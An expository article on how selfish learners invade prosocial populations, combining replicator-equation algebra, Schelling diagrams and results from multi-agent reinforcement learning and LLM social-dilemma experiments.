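# Invasion thresholds and tipping points when selfish learners spread through prosocial populations

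## Types, returns and thresholds: the background

An invasion threshold is the share of selfish agents in a population above which they earn more than agents who care about others, and so keep spreading. The idea is part of evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or decline according to what they earn. Researchers in multi-agent learning, where several programs learn in one environment at once, now apply the same mathematics to artificial agents. If a few agents that learn only for themselves enter a population where every agent gives some weight to what the others earn, the newcomers may out-earn the residents and multiply. The population as a whole may also get poorer, but either can happen without the other.

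### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which agents who each pursue their own interest leave the group worse off. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants that work for different users and share access to an online service with a limit on its traffic. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can serves its own user well, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to negotiate.

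In the textbook form of a social dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R is larger than P, larger than S and larger than the average of T and S, and if the players also have at least one of two reasons to defect. One is greed (T > R), where a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. The other is fear (P > S), where a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both. Going by the payoff orderings in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013), the stag hunt has only fear, the snowdrift game has only greed, and the harmony game has neither,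 so it is not a social dilemma.

Larger groups face the same tension. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each of n players either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game multiplies the total contributions by k and divides them equally among all players. With four players and k = 2, everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only half of its own unit, so a lone defector among three contributors earns 2.5 while they earn 1.5 each. A Schelling diagram plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other agents who cooperate. For this game, it would show two rising parallel lines, with the defector's line half a unit higher.

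### What an agent wants and what it does

A selfish learner changes its behaviour only to raise its own material payoff, which is the reward it receives from the game itself. In the model from *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), such a learner regularly compares its current strategy with a slightly altered one and switches if the altered one would give it a higher payoff, regardless of the effect on the other player.

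A prosocial learner's objective also includes other agents' payoffs, or how fairly payoffs are divided. One common design in the review by Du and colleagues mixes the agent's own reward with the group's average, using a weight β between 0 and 1. At β = 0, the agent is selfish. McAvoy and colleagues instead use a learner that tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players earn about the same, and to narrow the gap when they do not. These designs can fare very differently against selfish opponents, so knowing only that a learner is prosocial is little help in predicting how it will do.

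An agent's objective guides its choices but does not measure its success. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) defines an altruistic type that acts on the sum of its own payoff and its co-player's, while its success in the population depends on its own payoff alone. If an altruist gives up 1 so that its partner gains 3, the sum rises by 2, but the altruist loses ground to other types unless the gift changes what its partner does later.

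An agent's type is this fixed objective, and its behaviour is whatever it has learned to do in pursuit of it. Behaviour does not reliably reveal type, so counting defections does not give the selfish share of a population. When McAvoy and colleagues paired selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma 100,000 times, most pairs ended in mutual defection, but about 6% settled on mutual cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that purely selfish, short-sighted learners reach cooperation if they learn in a population where some adjust faster than others. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), self-interested reinforcement learners (agents that learn by trial and error from rewards) can come to cooperate when they value the future over a short-term temptation. Conversely, two of McAvoy and colleagues' prosocial learners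 can get stuck on a poor outcome in the stag hunt, where one player alone may be unable to improve things.

### Learning within a lifetime, spreading between lifetimes

Two processes run at different speeds. In the fast one, types stay fixed while agents meet, learn how to treat one another and collect material payoffs. In the slow one, types that earned more become more common. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, and *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces it to work by Güth and Yaari in 1992. It is indirect because selection acts on preferences only through the payoffs from the behaviour they produce.

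*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains that a type can spread genetically, when successful individuals have more offspring, or culturally, when others imitate them. The cultural interpretation is the natural one for AI assistants. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each with an assistant that is built on a language model and told to act either selfishly or for the collective. A user compares results with a random peer and may copy the peer's model and instruction, without needing to understand what the assistants are doing. The more the peer has outperformed the user, the more likely the user is to copy.

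Single-round payoffs are not always enough to predict which trait will spread. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) studies players who all learn for themselves but differ in how strongly they respond to payoff differences. In its prisoner's dilemma, the more responsive learner defects more and earns more, as expected. But the less responsive, more erratic learner can earn more in its snowdrift game, which has two stable outcomes, with each player preferring a different one. When the pair is in the outcome the erratic player likes less, that player abandons it almost half the time it gets the chance, losing little by doing so. The responsive player then adjusts, and the pair settles on the outcome the erratic player prefers.

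The comparison also depends on how many learning steps come before it, a number McAvoy and colleagues call the learning horizon. A prosocial learner may give things away in its early steps and earn them back only after its partner has adapted, so a comparison with a short horizon includes the early losses but not the later gains.

### The meta-game

To connect the timescales, researchers treat the whole learning process as a single move in a larger game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) calls this larger game a meta-game, a simplified model whose strategies are entire styles of play, such as "aggressive" or "tight" in poker. Here the strategies are the selfish and prosocial types, and an agent's payoff is what an agent of its type earns, on average, after it has learned against the other.

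Researchers usually can't calculate these payoffs, so they measure them. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe the simplest method, which is to run each combination of strategies many times in a simulator and take the mean payoffs. These estimates contain errors, but Tuyls and colleagues prove that if no estimate is off by more than ε, then at an equilibrium of the measured game no player could gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching strategies. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but when two types earn nearly the same, a small error can reverse which of them seems to be spreading.

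When agents meet in pairs, a meta-game between two types needs only four numbers.

| | against a prosocial agent | against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| a prosocial agent earns | a | b |
| a selfish agent earns | c | d |

Let x be the prosocial share of the population, so that 1 − x is the selfish share. If agents meet at random, the per-type returns are

π_P = ax + b(1 − x) for prosocial agents, and

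π_S = cx + d(1 − x) for selfish agents.

### The replicator equation and its rest point

The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, turns these returns into a forecast. A type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average π̄:

dx/dt = x(π_P − π̄).

The average is π̄ = xπ_P + (1 − x)π_S. Subtracting it from π_P leaves (1 − x)(π_P − π_S), and therefore

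dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_P − π_S) = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d].

The share stops changing when only one type is left, at x = 0 or x = 1. It also stops at any mixture in which both types earn the same, which makes the square bracket zero. Solving for x gives the interior rest point:

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

The denominator is the sum of two differences, a − c and d − b, whose signs largely determine which types can invade. Among prosocial agents, a − c is how much better a resident does than a selfish newcomer. If it is negative, selfish agents can invade, meaning they grow from a very small share. Among selfish agents, d − b is the resident's advantage over a prosocial newcomer, and if it is negative, prosocial agents can invade. The two differences again correspond to greed and fear, but they now compare types of agent instead of moves.

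The rest point lies between 0 and 1 only if the two differences have the same sign. When both are positive, it is unstable. If x rises slightly above x*, the bracket becomes positive, so prosocial agents earn more and x keeps rising. If x falls slightly below x*, it keeps falling. This is called bistability, and it means each type keeps the other out once it is common enough. The invasion threshold is the selfish share at the rest point, 1 − x* = (a − c)/(a − b − c + d). When both differences are negative, x returns to x* after any displacement, and the two types settle into a stable mixture. When the signs differ, one type takes over from any starting mixture.

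Which type spreads depends on how the two types fare against the same opponent. This means comparing a with c when the opponent is prosocial, and b with d when it is selfish. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent gets c and its prosocial partner gets b, but c can be larger than b without the selfish type spreading. In every game that McAvoy and colleagues examined, the selfish learner earned at least as much as its prosocial partner, yet in several of those games selfish learning died out.

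### One example, four outcomes

Suppose two prosocial agents earn 4 each when they meet, and two selfish agents earn 2 each, so that a = 4 and d = 2. An all-prosocial population is then twice as well off as an all-selfish one. With these values fixed, changing the payoffs in mixed pairs alone can produce every outcome.

| b | c | a − c | d − b | Ordering of payoffs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
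| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | stag hunt | bistable, with x* = 2/3 |
| 0 | 5 | −1 | 2 | prisoner's dilemma | selfish types always win |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | harmony game (b and c tied) | prosocial types always win |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 | snowdrift | the types coexist at one half |

With b = 0 and c = 3, selfish agents take over the population if their starting share is above one third and die out if it is below. At a selfish share of 20%, prosocial agents earn 3.2 and selfish agents earn 2.8, so the selfish share shrinks. At 40%, prosocial agents earn 2.4 and selfish agents earn 2.6, so it grows. Traulsen and Hauert would call the selfish type risk-dominant here because it wins from a larger range of starting points than the prosocial type, which needs a starting share above two thirds.

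When c rises to 5, the threshold disappears, because the formula gives x* = 2 and a share cannot exceed 1. A selfish agent in an almost wholly prosocial population now earns close to 5, while its neighbours earn close to 4. Selfish agents therefore spread, and they keep spreading as average earnings fall toward 2.

With b = 3 and c = 3, prosocial agents earn 1 more than selfish ones at every mixture. The denominator is zero, so there is no interior rest point, and even a handful of prosocial agents will take over. Prosocial agents can also take over when b and c differ. With b = 2.5 and c = 3.5, they do so from any starting mixture, even though the selfish agent earns more in each mixed pair.

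With b = 3 and c = 5, whichever type is rare earns more, so selfish agents invade a prosocial population and prosocial agents invade a selfish one. The population settles at half of each type, where both earn 3.5.

The names in the table describe the meta-game, which can differ from the game the agents play. Agents may play a prisoner's dilemma in every round and still, after enough learning, produce average payoffs ranked as in a stag hunt or a harmony game. Much of the disagreement about selfish invasion concerns when this happens.

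The equation assumes a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a small population, chance matters, and a few selfish agents may drift past a threshold they would not cross in a very large one. Traulsen and Hauert show that a single newcomer with no advantage takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. The formula for x* also assumes that agents play in pairs. In larger groups, the two return lines can become curves, which may cross more than once.

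### Two thresholds

The invasion threshold concerns the gap between the types' returns. The welfare threshold is the selfish share above which collective return, the material payoff of all agents added together, falls steeply, whichever type earns more. In the example the average return per agent is

W(x) = ax² + (b + c)x(1 − x) + d(1 − x)².

This curve falls smoothly, so any welfare threshold has to be a convention. A reasonable choice is the selfish share at which half the benefit of cooperation is lost, where the average has fallen from 4 to 3.

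| Mixed-pair payoffs | W(x) | Half the benefit is gone at a selfish share of | Selfish types spread when their share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, c = 3 | 3x² − x + 2 | 23% | above 33% |
| b = 0, c = 5 | x² + x + 2 | 38% | anything above zero |
| b = 3, c = 3 | 2x + 2 | 50% | never |
| b = 3, c = 5 | −2x² + 4x + 2 | 71% | below 50% |

The last two columns are largely unrelated. In the rows with b = 0, the population with c = 5 is richer than the one with c = 3 at every mixture of the two types, but its prosocial agents are certain to disappear. An observer who watched only total earnings would wrongly judge it the safer of the two. In the population with c = 3, a selfish share of 30% has already destroyed more than half the benefit of cooperation, yet prosocial agents still earn more than selfish ones, so the damage will repair itself if types are free to spread.

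The distinction matters in practice because measures that spread prosocial behaviour may cost more than the benefits they produce. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled an institution that pays agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. When each unit of reward cost the institution about 1.4 units to deliver, total welfare, net of that cost, was highest with only about half the population cooperating. Larger rewards increased cooperation but reduced total welfare. They also let agents reward or punish one another at their own expense. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward did, but less welfare.

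Willis and colleagues therefore measure welfare and the spread of strategies separately. They first fix the mixture of selfish and collective strategies in groups of 4 to 256 agents and record total welfare at each composition. They then let users copy one another in a separate simulation. This separation is especially useful for shared resources, where collective return can collapse at a specific share of selfish agents even though selfish agents out-earn the others at every share.

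### Three views

Researchers who accept this algebra can still disagree about which signs a − c and d − b usually have when the payoffs come from real learning agents. One view is that selfish learners win from any starting share, because a selfish agent among prosocial ones benefits from their restraint without restraining itself. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, populations of users drifted towards mostly selfish agents in this way when groups were large. A second view is that prosocial learners hold out as long as enough of them are present, but collapse once the selfish share passes a threshold. A third view, which McAvoy and colleagues' results support, is that certain prosocial learners win even when rare, because they teach selfish partners to cooperate and so earn more than selfish agents earn from one another.

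## What each type earns as selfish agents are added

The three views differ on what each type earns at different mixtures, and researchers can measure these earnings. They form groups with every mixture of two types of agent, from all of one to all of the other, and record what each type earns and what the group earns in total. Plotting these earnings gives a Schelling diagram with measured curves in place of the straight lines of the public goods game.

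Deciding what counts as cooperating is the hard part. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is one of two moves. Many experiments instead use small video games in which agents walk around a grid, pick apples and perhaps clean a river for hundreds of steps. In these games, cooperation is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent observes. Researchers have to design or train that policy before they can measure what it earns.

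### Measuring the curves

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set out a procedure that later studies follow in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Let R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) be the average payoffs of the cooperators and the defectors in a group that contains ℓ cooperators. Their diagram plots R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ). An agent with ℓ cooperating companions earns, on average, R_c(ℓ + 1) if it cooperates, because it adds one to the count, and R_d(ℓ) if it defects.

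Researchers have produced cooperating and defecting policies in several ways. Hughes and colleagues changed what some agents could do. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used different training rewards in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such games. Cooperators learned from a reward shared by the whole group, while each defector learned only from its own. The researchers then mixed the trained policies and averaged the earnings over 30 episodes. With language models, a written instruction can set the role, as in Willis and colleagues' tests of different group compositions.

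Researchers can sort human players after a game by what they did. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) did this for a river-cleaning game and found that the payoffs formed a roughly linear social dilemma. Players earned about 372 apples each when all cooperated and 110 when all defected.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

Suppose five agents live beside a river, and each of them gains 4 if at least three clean it. Cleaning costs the cleaner 1.

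| Number of other agents who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cleaner earns | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a non-cleaner earns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A game has greed if defectors earn more than cooperators when most of their companions cooperate (the right-hand end of the diagram), and fear if they earn more when few do (the left-hand end). This game has both. The smallest viable coalition is the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than they would if everyone defected. Here it is three, because three cleaners earn 3 each and a group without cleaners earns nothing.

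The group earns a total of 17 with three cleaners, 16 with four and 15 with five, so it does best with a mixture of types.

As with pairs, comparing agents in the same group is misleading. In a group with three cleaners, the cleaners earn 3 and the others earn 4, but a cleaner that stopped would earn 0, because only two cleaners would remain. The right comparison for a large population, where groups form at random, is between a cooperator and a defector with the same number of cooperating companions. If prosocial agents always cooperate and selfish agents always defect, the gap between their returns is

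π_P − π_S = Σ_j p_j(x)[C(j) − D(j)],

where C(j) and D(j) are the two curves and p_j(x) is the chance that j of an agent's companions are prosocial when the prosocial share is x. In the river game, cleaning pays only if exactly two companions clean, which happens with probability 6x²(1 − x)². The gap works out as 24x²(1 − x)² − 1, and this is positive for x between about 0.29 and 0.71.

Selfish agents can therefore invade a prosocial population, but they stop spreading at a share of about 29%. They take over only if they start above about 71%. Greed and fear together do not guarantee that selfish agents take over from every starting share, because payoffs at intermediate shares also matter. The result also depends on whom agents imitate. If agents copied only the better earners in their own group, non-cleaners would spread at every mixture.

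### Early curves from orchards, rivers and markets

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies selfish learners that pick apples in a shared orchard. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. An agent can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The diagram compares taggers, which use this beam, with non-taggers.

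After 3,000 training episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers at every mixture, so a selfish agent always did better to tag. But the average return of the whole group was highest at an intermediate mixture, with seven non-taggers, probably because tagged agents cannot pick apples, which gives the orchard time to recover. When the researchers disabled the tagging beam, agents learned much less sustainable policies.

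A two-player model can have such a peak only if a mixed pair earns more in total than two prosocial agents (b + c > 2a). Du and colleagues' definition of a two-player social dilemma rules this out by requiring R to exceed the average of T and S. Larger groups have no such guarantee, and removing the last few defectors may lower the average payoff.

The curves also changed as the agents learned, so a Schelling diagram is specific to a stage of learning. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered returns for both types. After 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five non-taggers, the same replacement raised taggers' returns and lowered non-taggers' returns.

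Hughes and colleagues measured curves for two games, each with five agents. In Harvest, another orchard game, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple on each step if at least three apples are nearby, a 0.5% chance if only one is, and no chance if there are none. In Cleanup, apples grow only while their water supply is clean enough, and agents have to leave the apples to clean it. The researchers enforced cooperation in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few remained. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. Both games met the definition of a social dilemma.

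Enforced roles can show what restraint is worth, but not whether agents would learn it. Hughes and colleagues therefore also trained agents that dislike unequal outcomes, with the objective

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0).

Here r_i is the agent's own payoff. The weight α measures a kind of envy, felt when others earn more, and β a kind of guilt, felt when the agent itself earns more. (In the games, the researchers smoothed the payoffs over time before comparing them.)

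In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-averse agents earned a large collective return, with two of the five regularly cleaning. But the researchers describe guilt-averse agents as quite exploitable, because cooperation required the whole group to be guilt-averse.

In Harvest, by contrast, a single envious agent among four ordinary selfish learners was enough to keep the orchard going. It fined agents that took too much, with each fine taking 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's, and the group lost a great deal to these fines. The number of selfish learners a group can tolerate thus depends heavily on the kind of prosocial learner and on the game. Hughes and colleagues measured group outcomes in these mixtures, so their results don't show whether the envious type would spread.

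Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, found a conflict between total and individual earnings in simulated markets. In groups of 10, 50 or 100, each agent chose how much to produce, and each unit earned less when total production was high. Some agents could also give away part of their earnings, which was split equally among the others.

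The paper gives a small example of how such payments can help everyone. Two agents see a coin that is worth 2 to one and 1 to the other. If both reach for it, each gets it half the time, so they earn 1 and 0.5 on average. If the agent that values it less holds back, and the other takes the coin and pays it 1, both end up with 1.

In the markets, total earnings rose with the number of sharers, and the effect was larger in larger groups. But non-sharers earned more than sharers. Sharers also maximised their own earnings and chose how much to give with that aim, so they were not prosocial learners. They made a single decision without memory, so they could not reward those who had shared before or exclude those who never had.

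### Newer curves, and language models with assigned roles

The nine games of Guo, Shi and colleagues produced curves of different shapes. Six, including three versions of the orchard, had fear but not greed, meaning that an agent did better by defecting if some of its companions defected, but better by cooperating if all of them cooperated. In a large population where groups form at random, prosocial agents in such games can keep out a few selfish ones.

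In the open orchard, a lone defector did severe damage because it took the last apple in a patch. In an orchard with two walled rooms, it took more than one defector to do severe damage, because a lone defector that emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other. In the remaining three games, greed was the main motive to defect. In one of these, the river game Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, so no smaller coalition could be viable.

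The height of these curves depends on how researchers train the cooperators. In Clean Up, agents that learned from a common reward had a mean return of about 970, while agents that gave a companion's reward half the weight of their own reached about 1,780. This is possibly because an agent that learns only from a common reward has trouble telling which of its actions helped. A diagram based on common-reward cooperators may therefore understate what a prosocial population can earn.

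Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, plotted the curves for language models. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna played an orchard game and a river game whose detailed rules they had to discover. The researchers told cooperators to value the group's total above their own score and defectors to care only about their own score. Agents couldn't talk to one another and didn't know the others' roles. The researchers ran every composition from zero to five cooperators three times. Each run had five trials of up to 400 steps, and agents could carry their notes from one trial to the next.

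In the orchard game, defectors earned more than cooperators however many of their companions cooperated. This game had both greed and fear, whereas the *SocialJax* orchards with trained agents had only fear. Although the two versions differ in their rules as well as their agents, the contrast is a reason not to treat the shape of the curves as a fixed property of "the harvest game". If each type stuck to its role, selfish agents would win this version from any starting share.

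The river game had greed without fear. An agent earned more by defecting when its four companions cooperated, but more by cooperating when all four defected, because apples grow only if someone cleans. With payoffs like these, either type can invade when rare in a large population with random groups. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one model and three runs for each group composition.

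A lone cooperator can do better than it would under universal defection and still earn less than the defectors around it. Something like this happened when Guo, Fang and colleagues put five different models into one group without assigned roles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river while two of the other models almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed group still collected more apples than any single-model group except the all-Claude one.

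When Claude shared the orchard only with its own copies, it let apples grow back. In the mixed group, the other models stripped the trees, and Claude gave up its restraint, concluding in its notes that saving apples was futile. The group emptied the orchard about as quickly as groups of the less restrained models did.

### Populations in which every type learns

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained agents in populations of 30, drawing five at a time to play. They described each agent's concern for others as an angle, from 0° for a selfish agent to 90° for an altruist, and varied the angles within each population.

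| Average angle | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return in Cleanup | −0.1 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 319 | 1,939 |
| Collective return in an orchard game | 553 | 659 | 764 | 861 | 1,168 |

As populations became more selfish, the total fell gradually in the orchard but collapsed in Cleanup. More altruism was not always better, since populations made up only of 90° altruists earned just 564 in Cleanup. In the orchard, they earned more than any mixed population, but a few agents got most of the apples. These figures relate the total to an average preference, so they may suggest a welfare threshold but don't show where an invasion threshold lies.

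Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, compared what different types of agent earned. They gave 16 agents nine different learning rewards.

| Type | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|
| selfish | its own payoff |
| utilitarian | the sum of both players' payoffs |
| norm-following ("deontological") | a penalty of 5 for defecting on a partner that last cooperated |
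| equality | a reward for equal payoffs |
| kindness | a reward of 5 for cooperating |
| anti-utilitarian | a higher reward the lower the sum of payoffs |
| malicious norm-following | a reward of 5 for defecting on a partner that last cooperated |
| inequality | a reward for unequal payoffs |
| aggression | a reward of 5 for defecting |

Tennant and colleagues classify the utilitarian, norm-following, equality and kindness types as prosocial. Only the utilitarian and equality types are prosocial learners in the strict sense, because their rewards depend on what the other player earns. The norm-following and kindness types are rewarded based on actions, regardless of the payoffs.

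Each of the nine populations had eight agents of a majority type and one of each of the other types. In every episode, each agent saw what all the others had last done, chose a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who cooperated got 3 each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 4 and its partner got nothing. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each available choice. Each agent learned how to choose partners separately from how to play, over 30,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs.

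Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, when the majority was utilitarian or kind. Kind agents went through an unstable period of growing defection before settling on almost full cooperation, while utilitarian agents took longer to learn to cooperate. With a norm-following majority, cooperation was only about 60%, although the norm-followers themselves cooperated nearly all the time. Cooperation was even lower when the majority valued equality, since mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. An anti-utilitarian majority produced the least cooperation.

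Selfish learners mostly defected whatever the majority. They cooperated most when the majority was equality agents, nearly 40% of the time. When the majority was utilitarian, selfish learners' cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Utilitarians kept cooperating with them, so they had little reason to change. A more cooperative majority therefore did not reliably make selfish learners more cooperative.

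The prosocial types generally earned lower game payoffs than the selfish and antisocial types. Norm-followers earned the least, partly because they chose partners that exploited them. Their reward consisted only of a penalty for defecting on a cooperator and did not include their own payoff. Because all agents sometimes acted at random, a norm-follower risked defecting by accident on a cooperative partner, but it could hardly break the norm with a habitual defector. Norm-followers therefore favoured anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which repeatedly defected on them.

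Partner choice also affected how often agents played. An agent chose one partner per episode, but any number of others could choose it. Since no payoff was negative, extra games could never lower an agent's total earnings. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well among norm-followers because they were chosen often and could exploit the agents that chose them.

These results support the view that selfish learners win, but they are not an invasion analysis. Tennant and colleagues measured each type only as one agent or as eight out of 16, always alongside all eight other types. They also totaled earnings over all of training, including the early episodes before agents had adapted to one another.

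### Behaviours and types

The main limit of most Schelling diagrams is that they show the returns of behaviours, while an invasion analysis needs the returns of types, and agents of a given type may keep learning as the mixture changes. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 would have counted as a cooperator because it showed restraint among its own copies, but it did not act as one among other models.

The payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used make it easy to see how learning can change the result. If an agent cooperates with frequency q and its partners cooperate with it with frequency p, it earns on average

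1 + 3p − q

per game. With fixed roles, partners do not respond to what the agent does. A cooperator and a defector then face the same p, and the cooperator always earns 1 less.

With learning partners, p can depend on q. An agent that always cooperates will earn more per game than one that always defects if partners cooperate with it over 33 percentage points more often. A diagram with fixed roles leaves out this effect, so a prosocial type can look certain to lose when it could win by changing what its partners learn. But in most of Tennant and colleagues' populations, selfish learners ended up cooperating only slightly more than 5% of the time, which suggests that their prosocial partners fell far short of the 33-point advantage.

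## The view that selfish learners take over from any starting share

If other agents do not respond to what an agent does, free-riding can give it an advantage whatever the mix of selfish and prosocial agents. The public goods game that Willis and colleagues use shows how large this advantage is and why it persists at every mix.

### A constant advantage

In this game, n players divide k times their total contributions equally. Assume that k is larger than 1, so that contributing benefits the group, but smaller than n. If j of an agent's companions contribute, the agent earns

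C(j) = k(j + 1)/n by contributing, and

D(j) = 1 + kj/n by keeping its unit.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the free-rider's advantage:

D(j) − C(j) = 1 − k/n.

The free-rider's advantage does not depend on j, the number of contributing companions, because their contributions add the same amount to both payoffs. The advantage comes from keeping a unit that would have returned only k/n to the free-rider. With k = 2, it is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

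Averaging over randomly formed groups leaves the advantage unchanged. If prosocial agents contribute and selfish agents do not, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −(1 − k/n)x(1 − x).

This is negative at every mixture, so there is no invasion threshold. The ratio of selfish to prosocial agents grows exponentially at the rate 1 − k/n. With k = 2, selfish agents go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 18 units of time in groups of four, and in about 9.5 in groups of 64.

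The average return per agent, W(x) = 1 + (k − 1)x, is linear in x. With k = 2, it falls from 2 to 1 as the share of selfish agents rises from 0 to 100%, dropping by 0.01 with each percentage point. Welfare therefore has no threshold either.

Learners would end up in these roles if they played the game once with each group. A selfish learner keeps its unit because that pays more whatever the others do. A prosocial learner that gives each companion's payoff a weight w, relative to its own, contributes if the benefit to the others, weighted by w, exceeds its own loss:

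w(n − 1)k/n > 1 − k/n, or w > (n − k)/[k(n − 1)].

With k = 2, a learner contributes only if its weight is above 1/3 in groups of four, or above about 0.49 in groups of 64. A learner with a weight of 0.2 keeps its unit and earns the same as a selfish learner, so it does not die out, because selection removes only the types that care enough to contribute.

Few of the measured Schelling diagrams have such regular curves, and in some the curves cross. An argument that selfish learners always win therefore cannot depend on the curves being straight.

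### Preferences choose actions, and payoffs choose preferences

Economists have such an argument. It uses the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences guide actions and material payoffs decide which preferences spread.

In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) describe each type as a utility function, which may rank outcomes differently from the material payoffs. Each agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility, given what it expects the others to do. Before the mixture of types changes, play settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its utility by changing only its own action.

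To test whether a type can last, researchers imagine a population entirely of that type and add a few newcomers of another. The resident type is evolutionarily stable against the newcomers if residents earn strictly more in every equilibrium, as long as the newcomers' share is small enough. It is unstable if some newcomer type, however rare, earns more in at least one equilibrium. Some types are neither stable nor unstable, for example because newcomers can behave exactly like residents and earn the same.

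The results depend heavily on whether players know each other's preferences. In Güth and Yaari's 1992 example, they did, and reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. The case for selfish takeover assumes that they do not.

### When nobody can tell who is selfish

Alger and Weibull set out four assumptions under which selfishness does well:

- The population is so large that no single agent affects its averages.
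- Groups form uniformly at random, so an agent's type has no influence on whom it meets.
- Types are continuous utility functions over the actions of the group's members.
- Each agent's type is private. The others know how common each type is but not which type they are facing.

The framework also requires play to be in equilibrium, with all agents of one type using the same strategy.

The core of the argument takes only a few steps. Because companions cannot see an agent's type, they cannot treat selfish and prosocial agents differently. Because groups form at random, both types also meet the same mixture of companions. They therefore face the same probabilities of every combination of actions by others. A selfish agent picks the action with the highest expected material payoff against those probabilities. A prosocial agent may pick the same action or a different one, but it cannot earn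 more. It follows that

π_P ≤ π_S at every prosocial share x,

and prosocial agents earn strictly less whenever their choice is not also the best one for their own material payoff. This holds for curved payoffs as well as straight ones, and for common types as well as rare ones.

*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) proves two versions of the result for unobservable types. Selfish preferences win from any starting mixture (global stability) in a large set of environments, and they at least survive small invasions (local stability) in essentially any standard environment. Both versions require the population to divide into many groups.

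Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, studied behaviour instead of types and concluded that if evolution selects agents by the material payoffs of their actions, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) extended this work by allowing every possible preference and varying the probability that players observe each other's preferences. When that probability is zero, a stable outcome must again be a Nash equilibrium of the material game.

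The difference between types and behaviour matters because other types can survive if their actions fit within the mix that selfish agents would produce. Suppose agents play a one-off snowdrift game in which mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns 3. Both actions pay the same when half of all actions are cooperative. If 30% of the agents always cooperate, selfish agents can bring the total to 50% by cooperating two times in seven. Everyone then earns 3.5 on average, so the unconditional cooperators persist. If unconditional cooperators start at 80%, selfish agents all defect and earn more, but only until the cooperators' share has fallen to one half. Selfish types therefore do not take over in this game, even though all the assumptions hold.

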